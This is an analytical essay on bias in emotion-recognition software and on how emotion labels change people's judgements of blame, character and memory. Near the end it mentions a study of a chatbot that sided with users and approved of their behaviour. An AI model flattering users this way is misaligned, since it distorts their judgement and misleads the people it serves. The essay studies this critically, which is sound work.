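Affect-recognition programs may make some mistakes, such as labeling concentration as anger, more often for some groups than for others. To test this, researchers run the programs on faces or texts from different groups and compare the labels. Most of these audits find that some groups get more wrong negative labels than others, but the audits vary a lot in quality and don't all agree about which groups receive the most.

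### Negative labels for smiling faces

Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) was an early audit of commercial programs. Khan and Stinson note that it used a small set of faces and only two racial categories, so they carried out a larger audit.

Khan and Stinson first checked whether the training pictures in AffectNet and RAF-DB show natural expressions, as they are supposed to. They judged 46.5% of 381 AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB pictures to be posed. No standard method for this exists, so they made their own rules. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks did not rise. For other expressions, they looked for recognisable actors, plain studio backgrounds, or people who faced the camera under bright artificial light. The figures are rough. The rule for smiles relies on the Duchenne smile, which many judo winners did not make, so it may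 count some natural smiles as posed. The other rules can miss pictures posed outdoors. Khan and Stinson also sampled each emotion equally, so the percentages don't describe the full datasets, which contain far more happy faces.

They then tested two programs, one trained on each dataset, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 photographs that observers had sorted into seven racial groups. They sampled 2,650 faces from the results, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of race and predicted emotion. They counted how many of the faces labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling and how many had no visible expression. The last column of the table shows the remaining faces with those labels.

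| Observed race | Smiling | No expression | Some other expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 33% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

When the programs gave a white person a negative label, the face had an expression other than a smile 44% of the time, compared with only 16% for a Black person. Every other group had significantly more expressionless faces among its negative labels than white people did. The differences in smiling were significant for all groups except Latino and Middle Eastern people.

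Khan and Stinson conclude that the programs were more likely to give negative labels to people who weren't white, even when they were smiling. That may well be true, but these percentages don't establish it, because they are shares of the negative labels, not of smiling people. Suppose a program wrongly gives a negative label to 2% of smiling people of every race and labels every scowl correctly. If one group's photographs contain 700 smiles and 100 scowls, and another's contain 700 smiles and 40 scowls, each group gets 14 wrong labels. These make up 12% of the first group's negative labels and 26% of the second's. To compare the programs' error rates for each group, the researchers would also have had to count the smiles that were labelled correctly.

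Whatever the reason for the difference, a negative label from such a program was weaker evidence of a negative expression when the person was Black than when they were white.

Khan and Stinson could not tell whether the datasets' annotators had labelled darker faces more negatively, because only 4% of the training pictures they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones.

### Western and Taiwanese faces

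*The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) compared two popular programs, FaceReader and DeepFace, on posed photographs from two Western and two Taiwanese collections. FaceReader is commercial, while DeepFace is free and was trained to recognise emotions on FER2013. The researchers kept only pictures where at least 90% of human raters agreed on the emotion, so the expressions were clear to people. Too few fearful and disgusted faces met this threshold to be worth analysing.

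| Expression | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93% | 68% | 65% |
| Angry | 98% | 65% | 86% | 62% |
| Sad | 100% | 59% | 79% | 48% |

Both programs were less accurate on Taiwanese faces, particularly for anger and sadness. This was true of FaceReader even with its setting for East Asian faces turned on, so a separate model for a group doesn't guarantee that the model works.

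Across all four expressions, FaceReader's accuracy was 99.6% for Western faces and 89% for Taiwanese ones. These figures understate the gap, because happy faces, which are easy to recognize, made up 58% of the Taiwanese pictures and 41% of the Western ones. If the Taiwanese pictures had contained the same mix of expressions as the Western ones, FaceReader would have scored about 81% on them.

Age differences between the collections inflate the gap, however. Only the Taiwanese collections included older adults, and FaceReader labeled 77% of their faces correctly, compared with 92% of younger Taiwanese faces. Without the older faces, the overall gap would shrink from about 11 percentage points to 8.

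The results for anger differed sharply between the two collections. FaceReader correctly labelled 17 of 19 angry faces in the collection posed by professional performers, but only 5 of 15 in the other, where two-thirds of the people were older adults. The programs' errors might therefore be due to age or amateur posing as much as to the faces being Taiwanese. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use these programs to compare happiness across cultures. That seems reasonable for FaceReader but too favourable to DeepFace, which missed 11% of the happy Taiwanese faces and none of the Western ones.

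### Anger in African American English

Dorn and colleagues tested whether programs misclassify emotion in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In "They be the real troublemakers", for example, "be" means that they usually are. The researchers scored 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 by how many features of the dialect each contained. They then sampled 875 tweets, about half of them with high scores.

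Three African American annotators who speak the dialect decided which emotions the high-scoring tweets expressed. All the annotators, most of whom didn't speak it, labelled the rest. The researchers compared these labels with the output of several programs, including SpanEmo, which is popular with social media researchers.

Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo wrongly marked 25% of those in general American English as angry and 60% of those in the dialect.

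As with scowls, the share of "anger" labels that are correct, called precision, depends on how common anger is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate (the share of tweets that are angry), $r$ is the recall (the share of angry tweets that the program finds) and $f$ is the false positive rate. Suppose 10% of tweets are angry in both groups and SpanEmo finds 80% of them, which is about its average recall over all emotions in the sample. Out of 1,000 tweets, 100 are angry and it finds 80. It also wrongly marks as angry 225 of the other 900 tweets if they are in general American English and 540 if they are in the dialect. Its precision is therefore 26% (80 out of 305) for general American English and 13% (80 out of 620) for the dialect. The table also gives results for higher base rates.

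| Share of tweets that are angry | Precision, general American English | Precision, African American English |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 13% |
| 30% | 58% | 36% |
| 50% | 76% | 57% |

In the example with a 10% base rate, both groups are equally angry, yet the program labels 305 tweets as angry in one group and 620 in the other. A researcher who used it to map anger across a city would conclude that people who write in the dialect are about twice as angry.

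Dorn and colleagues made such a map. The programs they ran on the full dataset predicted more anger in neighbourhoods where more residents were African American, with a median correlation of 0.27, and less anger where more residents were white (−0.51). Neighbourhoods may really differ in how much anger people express, so these correlations alone don't prove bias. But the false positives in the labelled sample are a good reason not to trust the map.

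Language models had a similar problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in dialect tweets as in other tweets, although its average false positive rate was only 12%. It was also four times as likely to miss joy in dialect tweets. Latimer, a version of the same model with extra training on more diverse texts, did only slightly better on both.

Swearing explains some of the errors. Words such as "ass", which speakers of the dialect often use just for emphasis, were among the features most strongly associated with the programs' labels. Verbs without the usual "-s", as in "she walk", were also among them, although this kind of grammar does not indicate how someone feels.

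SpanEmo's precision, averaged over all emotions, was 33% for the whole sample and 35% for dialect tweets. This average alone would have hidden the problem, because it made the model seem slightly better on dialect tweets.

The study's three annotators can't represent everyone who speaks the dialect, and only one person labelled 24% of the dialect tweets. The tweets are at least twelve years old, and slang changes quickly. The researchers also counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score of just 0.05, which probably produced many of the false positives in both groups. A stricter threshold would reduce these but might not close the gap between the groups, since GPT-4o mini, which names emotions directly, also showed a gap. The anger labels are probably the most reliable part of the study, because the three African American annotators agreed more about anger (a kappa of 0.71) than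 about any other emotion.

### Angry men and sad women

People apply different emotion words to the same behaviour in men and women. In a 1976 experiment by John and Sandra Condry, participants watched an infant react and tended to call the reaction anger if they thought the infant was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models in *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024). They gave models a situation and a gender and asked what emotion the model itself would feel, and the answers followed gender stereotypes, according to *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

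Herbert's team had models label someone else's emotion instead, which is closer to what affect recognition software does. They took 1,000 written descriptions of photographs and made a copy of each with only the gender swapped, so "the woman" became "the man". Six language models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek, then chose from 26 emotions for each description.

The researchers' results suggest almost the opposite of their conclusion that most of the models were significantly biased for at least one emotion. Only four of their 155 statistical tests found a significant difference between men and women, and about eight would have done so by chance if there were no bias. The four concerned confusion, pleasure, anticipation and sensitivity. No model showed a significant gender difference for anger, sadness or fear.

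The models may still have been biased, because the tests compared only how often each emotion appeared in total. They would not detect a model that labelled women sad more often at funerals and men sad more often at football matches. But if the stereotype of angry men and sad women had much effect, it should have shown up in the totals. The two studies may both be right, because a model that relies on stereotypes when prompted to answer as a woman may still use the details of a text when labelling a woman's emotions.

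AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, found much stronger effects in a role-playing task. They prompted four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to play a person of a given age, race and gender, such as a 25-year-old Black man. Each model rated that person's reaction to 600 news headlines on six scales, for example as calm, neutral or angry. Half the headlines were false, and each was shown with and without a note saying whether it was true.

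Of the 84 statistically significant comparisons between Black and white characters, 82 gave the Black characters more negative emotions. The gap was about as large for headlines unrelated to race, immigration or policing, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because Black readers might have more reason to be upset by news on such topics. For the unrelated headlines, the median odds ratio was 0.59, so if a white character had a 50% chance of a rating above some point on a scale, a Black character had about a 37% chance.

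The models also mostly assigned more negative emotions to female characters than to male ones. GPT-5.4 mini attributed more anger to women than to men when false headlines appeared without a note, which contradicts the stereotype that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found.

The models in this experiment generated imagined reactions, so the results don't show that the models would misread a message from a real Black customer. AlDahoul and colleagues also didn't compare the models' ratings with real people's. The results are more directly relevant to companies that use language models to predict how different customers will react, because those predictions may be little more than stereotypes.

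### What an angry person looks like to an image generator

Image generators do the reverse of affect recognition, turning an emotion word into a face. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) prompted four Western and four Chinese generators for portraits of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or of a person with no emotion specified. Each generator made 1,000 faces for each prompt, or 56,000 in total. Another program then estimated the age, race and gender of every face.

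The emotion named in the request affected the apparent age, race and gender of the people pictured. When the request didn't mention an emotion, 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old and 7.5% between 40 and 59. For "angry", 40% looked between 20 and 39 and 54% between 40 and 59. For "disgusted", the share of white faces rose from 49% to 81%, and the share of Asian faces fell from 26% to 2%. All four negative emotions produced more men.

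Bias in one kind of model does not reliably predict bias in another. The image generators drew more men for both sadness and fear, although people tend to associate these emotions with women, and Wei and colleagues note that language models do too. The image generators also made people with negative emotions whiter, while AlDahoul's models gave Black characters more negative emotions.

The Western and Chinese generators had similar biases. Three of the four Chinese generators produced more white faces when the requests were in Chinese. The fourth, Kolors, drew almost no women when the request was in Chinese, although 46% of its faces were female when the same request was in English.

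An image generator that draws men when asked for an angry person might not call men angry when labeling photographs, just as people who often scowl when angry may not usually be angry when they scowl. But generated faces could affect recognition software if developers use them as training data. A program trained to recognize disgust from these pictures would have almost no examples of disgusted Asian faces.

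The generators may have picked up some of these associations from photographs on the web. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, examined a sample from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures that developers have used to train many image generators. They downloaded about 464,000 pictures, found 79,902 usable faces, and had programs estimate each person's age, race, gender and emotion. To measure how strongly a group and an emotion went together, they used a score called Ducher's Z. When the two occur together more often than chance predicts, it is

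$$Z = \frac{p_{gy} - p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g,\,p_y) - p_g\,p_y}$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of faces that belong to the group, $p_y$ the share that show the emotion, and $p_{gy}$ the share that do both. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the strongest possible. The score for men and anger was 0.42. If 60% of all the faces are men, which is close to the researchers' estimate, about 77% of the angry faces are men. Women had a weaker association with happiness (0.19). People under 30 were less common among the angry faces, which fits Wei's study, where the angry faces were middle-aged. Associations between race and emotion were subtle and depended on which program estimated race.

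However, the program that labelled the emotions matches human labels on only 66.4% of AffectNet's test pictures. If it tends to mistake men's neutral faces for angry ones, it would find too many angry men in any collection. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues checked age, race and gender with two programs but emotion with only one, so they can't separate a bias in the pictures from a bias in the program. They acknowledge that they would need human labels to do so. Those labels would help but wouldn't settle the question, since Condry's participants had a similar bias.

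### Skewed data, skewed labels or real differences

A program might call one group angry more often than another for three main reasons. Its training data could contain too few people from that group, or show them mostly with certain emotions. Annotators could have labelled the same expression differently depending on who made it. Or the groups could differ in how they express anger or how often they feel it.

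Collecting more pictures helps if a group is missing from the data, but not if the new pictures repeat old associations between groups and emotions. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite earlier work on facial expressions which found that unequal numbers of, for example, men and women had only modest effects on a program's predictions, while a link between a group and an emotion could affect them strongly. A developer who balanced a dataset by adding thousands of smiling women could therefore make the program more likely to label women as happy.

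An accurate program should give groups different labels if they really differ, as men and women may if men scowl more in photographs. Herbert and colleagues defined an unbiased model as one that gives men and women each emotion equally often. That definition makes sense in their experiment because the descriptions were identical apart from gender, but it would be the wrong test for photographs of real people.

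Comparing descriptions that differ only in a word such as "woman" is also the best way to rule out real differences in expression, because nobody's face or choice of words can explain a different label. This method can't distinguish skewed data from skewed labels, since a model could have learned the same stereotype from either.

Dorn's study provides the most direct evidence about labels, because annotators from both groups read some of the same tweets, so any disagreement must come from the readers. The researchers give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which is often friendly teasing between African Americans. Annotators who didn't speak the dialect saw more disgust in the dialect tweets than those who did, and most of the programs' labels for joy, anger and disgust were closer to the non-speakers' labels.

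The African American annotators found more anger overall than the outsiders did, and more of every other emotion except disgust. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that models detect too much anger because outsiders labeled their training data. The outsiders may have seen anger in different tweets, or SpanEmo's training data may have had too little of the dialect for it to learn when swearing is friendly.

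The causes are even harder to separate in the studies of faces. Khan and Stinson's results probably reflect errors caused by the data or the labels, since a real difference in mood can't easily explain why a program calls a smiling person angry, but the training pictures included too few dark-skinned faces to tell which. In Li's comparison, the programs may have been trained on too few Taiwanese faces, or the people in the photographs may have posed anger differently from Europeans. Age could also explain some of the errors.

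A better experiment would add thousands of dialect tweets to SpanEmo's training data and train the program twice, first with labels from outsiders and then with labels for the same tweets from people who speak the dialect. If the first version mislabeled tweets as angry no more often in the dialect than in general American English, the original program was probably trained on too little of the dialect. If only the second version achieved this, the labels were the problem. If neither did, calm and angry tweets in the dialect may be hard to tell apart from the words alone. To find out whether one group is angrier, the researchers would also have to ask the people who wrote the tweets.

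## How an emotion label changes moral judgement of a person

A wrong "angry" label harms a person mostly by changing how others see and treat them. Psychologists have studied how people judge someone who seems angry, sad or ashamed, usually without software involved. Their research suggests that once people think they know what someone is feeling, they readily decide who is at fault, what the person will do next and what the person is like in general.

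### Working backwards from an emotion

Hareli and Hess (2019), in *The Reverse Engineering of Emotions*, start from appraisal theory, which holds that a person's evaluation of an event produces an emotion. If so, an observer who knows the emotion can reconstruct the evaluation. They write that emotions are "like short and simple stories". These stories resemble Russell's scripts for anger and sadness, but they also include how much power the person feels they have. Angry people feel able to do something about the wrong, while sad people feel unable to undo the loss. Ashamed people also feel powerless over events, but they blame themselves. Fear suggests a threat and an urge to get away from it.

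Observers then draw conclusions about the person's character. Someone who responds to a setback with anger presumably feels able to handle it, so observers may conclude that the person is confident and capable in general. They may also conclude that the person is aggressive, which can affect how they treat that person.

Suppose software at an insurance company marks a caller's voice as angry because it is loud and high. A supervisor reads the log, assumes the caller feels cheated and expects her to keep arguing, so he adds a note that she is difficult. The next agent reads the note and is curt with her. The caller may have raised her voice only because she was on a noisy street, and even if she was angry, one call is weak evidence that she is a difficult person.

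Hareli and Hess tested part of this process in 2010 by asking participants to imagine interviewing a job candidate. Participants read the candidate's account of a failure in a previous job, in which the candidate reported reacting with anger, sadness or no emotion. They then rated the candidate's character and how they thought the candidate had seen the failure. The more urgent they thought the failure had seemed to an angry candidate, the more aggressive they judged the candidate to be. They judged unemotional candidates colder, apparently because those candidates didn't seem to find the failure unpleasant or wrong.

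This evidence is unusually relevant to software because participants learned the emotion from a description and never saw a face. It is weaker evidence about the order in which participants made these judgements. They might have first decided that the candidate was aggressive and then guessed that the failure had seemed urgent, and the two ratings would still have been correlated.

An emotion label can also affect what people think of someone other than the person labelled. In a 1982 experiment by Bernard Weiner and colleagues, participants learned how a teacher had reacted to a student's failure. They took anger to mean that the teacher thought the student hadn't tried, pity to mean that the teacher thought the student lacked ability, and guilt to mean that the teacher accepted responsibility. A program that wrongly labels a customer "angry" might therefore damage the reputation of the employee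 who served them.

Scherer and colleagues propose that people who see only a face first infer how the person evaluates the situation, then name the emotion. They describe an earlier experiment with actors in which facial movements helped viewers recognise emotions partly by conveying general qualities, such as how pleasant or dominant the person seemed. People who read a label have to work back from the name to the evaluations, and can easily add something that the face didn't show. On Scherer's account, a lowered brow can mean merely that something is in the person's way, whereas the label "angry" also suggests that somebody put it there and was wrong to do so.

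A person's later behaviour may not correct a wrong emotion label. Hareli and Hess discuss someone who shows anger at another person but doesn't retaliate. Observers may conclude that the offender is the person's boss and that the person fears losing their job. Such guesses are often sensible, but if a program wrongly labels a man "angry" and he then sits quietly through a meeting, he may seem to be controlling his anger.

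Hareli and Hess describe these everyday theories of emotion as Western, so people in other cultures may draw different conclusions. Trobriand adolescents saw the face that Western viewers call fearful as threatening. On Ifaluk, the word *song* always implies that somebody has done wrong.

### Emotional women and men having a bad day

People also explain the same emotion differently depending on who shows it. In *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day* (Barrett and Bliss-Moreau, 2009), 48 students looked at 32 faces showing moderate anger, fear, sadness or disgust. Each face appeared above a reason for the emotion, such as "Got yelled at by the boss" or "Buried a family pet". Across participants, each reason appeared with both men and women. After seeing every pairing four times, the students saw the faces alone and made a snap judgement about whether each person was "emotional" or "having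 a bad day".

The students chose "emotional" in an average of 3.46 out of 8 judgements for men and 4.07 for women, or about 43% and 51%. Male and female students did this equally. In a second experiment, half the faces were blends of a man and a woman, and the researchers changed the hair to make them look male or female. The students called 45% of the masculine-looking faces emotional and 52% of the feminine-looking ones.

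The gap is only seven or eight percentage points, and both answers can be true, since someone can be emotional because they are having a bad day. But the gap appeared even though everyone had read a good reason for each expression. The students remembered the women's reasons at least as well as the men's, so forgetting doesn't explain it. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau suggest that people may take a woman's being upset as a sign of what she is like, and a man's as a sign of what has happened.

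*Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?* (Brescoll and Uhlmann, 2008) linked the status people give an angry person to how they explain the anger. Participants gave a woman lower status if she expressed anger, whether she was a trainee or a chief executive. They tended to attribute women's anger to character ("she is an angry person") and men's to circumstances. When participants learned of an outside reason for the anger, the difference between men and women disappeared.

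This seems to conflict with Barrett and Bliss-Moreau's result, where giving reasons for the emotion didn't remove the bias. The difference may be that Barrett and Bliss-Moreau asked for gut reactions, while people deciding how much status a colleague deserves have more time to consider what made her angry. In either case, a program that outputs only "angry" leaves out the reason for the anger.

Anger can also improve someone's reputation. Hareli and Hess cite research in which people who reacted to failure with anger seemed more competent than people who reacted with sadness or guilt. They add that the effect may reverse if the anger seems out of place. So even if a company's program labels men and women "angry" equally often and equally accurately, the label could still help some of the men and harm the women. The usual comparisons of error rates wouldn't detect this bias, because it comes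 from the people who read the labels.

### Hostility in Black boys

Adults may also see more hostility in Black boys' misbehaviour than in white boys'. In *Preservice teachers' racialized emotion recognition, anger bias, and hostility attributions* (2018), 40 trainee teachers watched videos of Black and white boys misbehaving with other children at school. They rated the Black boys' behaviour at 3.37 on average and the white boys' at 2.12, on a scale from 1 (not hostile at all) to 5 (very hostile), according to North Carolina State University, which publicised the results.

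That is a large difference on a five-point scale, but the study was small and included only four boys, so the ratings may partly reflect what those particular boys did. The researchers called the results preliminary and said they didn't know whether such perceptions affect how teachers discipline Black students.

If trainee teachers have this bias, a program's "angry" label may look like independent confirmation of a teacher's suspicion. Suppose a teacher and a program each mislabel 20 of 100 calm pupils as angry. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about roughly four pupils, so the program is a useful second opinion. But if the program was trained on judgements by people who share the teacher's bias, both may be wrong about the same 20, and their agreement adds almost no evidence. Programs that wrongly detect anger more often in African American English would provide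 this false confirmation.

### Remembering a face by its label

An emotion label can also change how people remember a face, so a teacher who doubts a label may not be able to check it by remembering the child's expression. In *Effects of emotion concepts on perceptual memory for emotional expressions*, Halberstadt and Niedenthal (2001) showed participants computer-made blends of a happy and an angry expression on the same person's face. Each blend appeared with the word "happy" or "angry", and participants had to explain why the person felt that way. Later they watched a film in which the face changed gradually from angry to happy, and tried to stop it at the expression they had seen. They remembered a face as angrier if they had explained its anger than if they had explained its happiness.

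The researchers found the same thing with blends of anger and sadness, which are more common in real life. The full effect appeared only when participants had explained the emotion, not when they had just seen the word. It made no difference whether they explained it aloud or only imagined doing so.

In *Emotional Conception*, Halberstadt, Winkielman and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with 27 students, who looked at each blend for 30 seconds while silently explaining the emotion. This time the researchers also paired some faces with words such as "reliable" and "messy", which are pleasant or unpleasant but don't name emotions. These words had no effect on memory. Participants remembered the "happy" faces as clearly happier than they had been. They also remembered the "angry" faces as angrier, but that shift was small enough to be chance. There is therefore better evidence that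 the two labels differ in their effects than that "angry" has an effect on its own.

The researchers have two reasons to doubt that participants just remembered the word and adjusted their answers to fit it. In a previous study, how well people remembered the words was unrelated to how much the words had distorted their memory of the faces. In this one, electrodes recorded the activity of participants' smiling and frowning muscles. When participants saw the blends again without words, their frowning muscles were less active for the faces that had earlier been called happy. They seem to have been reacting to a face they now saw as happy, although the picture hadn't changed.

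In *Language shapes perceptual memory for emotion*, Doyle and Lindquist describe experiments in which putting a face into words shifted people's memory of it towards the description. The New Daily (2020) reports on experiments at the University of Queensland in which participants read a phrase such as "This person is feeling", completed with an emotion word, and then judged photographs of faces. The researchers concluded that verbal cues can influence judgements of faces as much as expressions do.

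These results are a particular problem for workplaces where someone has to write a report about a label. For example, a camera system might label a shopper as angry, and a security guard might have to write down why. He recalls that the shopper had just argued with a cashier. When a manager later asks whether the shopper really looked angry, the guard may honestly remember an angrier face than he saw. The manager would then have both the label and the guard's account, but the account would be partly based on the label. The guard could check the recording instead, although the label might also affect how he sees it.

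### Learning from a biased program

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a program's answers, whereas nobody in the memory experiments thought a computer had chosen the words. Fifty people first saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder and half were happier, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it labelled about 65% of new groups "more sad".

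The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. To show this, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". Nothing in the pictures predicted these labels, so the network learned the best available strategy, which was to answer "more sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. When the researchers instead used correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3%. Emotion datasets are often too close to the first case, since annotators disagree about so many faces.

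New participants then did the task with the biased network. They answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two disagreed, participants changed their answer 33% of the time. They also learned the network's bias. Before working with it, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last of six rounds, they chose it 61% of the time in their first answers, before seeing the network's answer for that face.

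The researchers also varied where the answers came from and what participants believed about them:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 33% | 61% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 55% |
| Other people | Network | 32% | 55% |
| Other people | Other people | 11% | No significant increase |

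People changed their answers two to three times as often when they thought they were disagreeing with a computer. Their own judgement shifted most when the answers came from a computer and also appeared to come from one.

Working with software can also make people more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Such an algorithm is easy to make because the researchers know where every dot is going, but nobody has an equally good way to check what a stranger feels.

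The face experiment is good evidence that people can absorb a program's bias about emotion. But participants only judged whether the average of 12 faces was sad or happy, not whether anyone deserved blame. Another experiment by the same researchers came closer to a judgement of blame. After seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, participants became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. That judgement was about a person's social role, though, and had little to do with emotion.

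### Serena Williams without the stadium

A wrong label can seem right when nothing else in the picture contradicts it. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) begins with a close-up of a woman's face and describes her as "screaming in terror". Her eyebrows are furrowed, her eyes tightly shut and her mouth wide open. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams celebrating after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

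Someone who believes the woman is terrified will assume she is the victim of something dangerous, and would probably want to help her or call the police. If the caption were "angry", they would look for someone who had wronged her. In the stadium, they might suspect the umpire or her opponent, and wonder whether she was about to shout at that person. They might also decide she was a bad loser, although she had just won. Because Williams is a Black woman, "angry" would also fit a stereotype that some readers already hold.

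The label "triumphant" implies instead that Williams has achieved something difficult and that nobody has done anything wrong, so the natural response is to applaud. None of Ekman's six words means triumph. "Happy" is the closest, but it doesn't imply that she earned the feeling, and a program that identifies happiness by a smile might not assign that label to this face.

Barrett uses the photograph to show that the meaning of a face depends on its context. It is a demonstration, not an experiment, and it combines two effects. Readers don't see the stadium, and they also read a confident caption about what the face shows. Some might have guessed triumph or pain from the cropped face if Barrett hadn't mentioned terror first. Affect-recognition software often does both, cropping the image to the face and then supplying an emotion word.

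### One downcast face, four captions

The Williams photograph has a right answer, but many pictures don't contain enough information to determine one. For example, after someone breaks a child's model aeroplane in a classroom, a photograph might show a ten-year-old boy standing near the pieces and looking at the floor. Each caption in the table could plausibly describe his face.

| Caption | What seems to have happened | Who seems to be at fault | What an adult might do |
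|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | He has lost something he cared about | Somebody else, or nobody | Comfort him |
| Fearful | Someone or something is threatening him | Whoever is frightening him | Reassure him and find out who it is |
| Ashamed | He did something that he regrets | He is, and he knows it | Let him apologise |
| Sulking | He didn't get his way and resents it | He is, at least for his attitude | Ignore him or tell him off |

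The ordinary meanings of these words are enough to make the captions work as an accusation. "Ashamed" sounds sympathetic, but it comes close to a confession. If the boy is innocent, wrongly labelling him "ashamed" could do him more harm than wrongly labelling him "sad", because a teacher might then stop looking for the child who broke the aeroplane.

"Sulking" goes further because it implies that the boy has no good reason to be upset, or is making too much of a small one. If another boy broke the aeroplane and the teacher blamed this one, "hurt" or "indignant" would be fairer. A camera couldn't detect the difference from his face, because it depends on whether the teacher was right to blame him.

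The boy may also be looking down out of respect for an adult, in which case all four captions are wrong. A program with Ekman's six categories could label him "sad" or "fearful" but not "ashamed" or "sulking", the two captions that blame him directly. But if the program labelled him "angry" because his brows were lowered, the teacher might still decide he was sulking.

### Guilt, shame and remorse

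Ekman's list has a word for blaming other people, "anger", but none for blaming oneself. Some lists add contempt, which is also directed at others. Scherer and colleagues used 13 emotions, including contempt and pride, but not guilt, shame or remorse. But GoEmotions, the list for text, includes remorse and embarrassment.

Remorse depends heavily on facts that a face can't show. Remorseful people believe that they did something, that it was wrong and that they should have acted differently. A defendant who regrets committing a burglary could look just as miserable in court as one who only regrets being caught.

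Leaving these words out still affects the people who are labelled. The program has an accurate word for someone who blames another person for an accident, but for someone who blames himself, the best label available may be "sad". That label suggests that something bad happened to him and leaves out that he accepts responsibility, which is often what other people most want to know before they forgive him.

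From about 2000, the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues studied which emotions people attribute to their own group and to outsiders. They distinguished emotions that people also see in animals, such as fear and anger, from those that people regard as uniquely human, such as remorse and nostalgia. Participants tended to attribute more of the uniquely human emotions to their own group. Leyens called this infrahumanisation, because it treats outsiders as slightly less human. The tendency held for unpleasant uniquely human emotions as well as pleasant ones, so simple dislike of outsiders doesn't explain it well.

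A short list of basic emotions leaves out complex emotions for everyone being labelled, so it doesn't discriminate in this way by itself. But the people who read the labels often aren't the people being labelled. A manager knows from her own experience that she can feel guilty and defensive at the same time. If she learns about her staff's emotions mostly from a program, they may seem to her to have only simple ones. This would resemble the pattern Leyens found, although his experiments didn't involve software and can't show that labels would cause it.

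A judge looking for remorse in a defendant's face might treat the label "sad" as the closest match and "angry" as a sign that remorse is missing. The second inference would be especially unfair to innocent defendants, who have nothing to feel remorse for and, if anger is a response to being wronged, have good reason to be angry.

Adding "remorse" to the list could make this worse. The program would still analyze only the defendant's face, so its score would be a guess about what he believes about his own conduct. Judges now have to make that guess themselves, and others can question it. A remorse score of 12% would look like a measurement, even though the program has no way to measure remorse.

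### Do people ignore machine labels?

People may not believe the software. Georgia Tech researchers let people try an emotion-recognition system in workshops, and one of the researchers told Georgia Tech (2025) that many of them "challenged the basic idea that you can infer someone's emotions from their expression alone". Glickman and Sharot's participants kept their own answer in two-thirds of their disagreements with the network.

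However, people can doubt a program and still be influenced by it. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) tested this with people's own emotions, about which they should be hard to fool. The researchers measured the skin conductance of 64 participants, which changes as people sweat. They told some participants that the readings showed how "alert and engaged" they were, told others that the readings showed how "stressed" they were, and gave the rest no interpretation. The study reported that these descriptions significantly affected how participants thought they felt. Participants said they had ways of testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had access to hidden information about their emotions.

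If people change their minds about their own feelings because of a sensor reading, they may be at least as willing to accept a camera-based label for a stranger's feelings. The label might be less persuasive than a reading from a sensor on the skin, though, because people can compare it with the stranger's face.

People may also fail to notice the influence. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with dots, participants thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the two had affected them equally. So someone who sincerely says they ignore the software's labels could be wrong.

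A warning on an emotion label might not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a chatbot took the user's side in a personal problem and treated the user's behaviour as morally acceptable. Warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. People may be readier to accept praise for their own behaviour than criticism of a stranger's, so the result might not apply to emotion labels. It is still a reason to doubt that Amazon's note about what its labels mean would stop customers from misreading them.

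The objection is stronger for the later steps, for which there is no evidence from machine-made labels. Glickman and Sharot showed that a program's answers can change which emotion people see in faces, and *On Being Told How We Feel* showed something similar for people's own feelings. The evidence that an emotion affects judgements of blame, character and status comes from experiments in which people saw an expression or read a human's description of one. A manager might accept a program's label of an employee as angry and still not think less of him for it.

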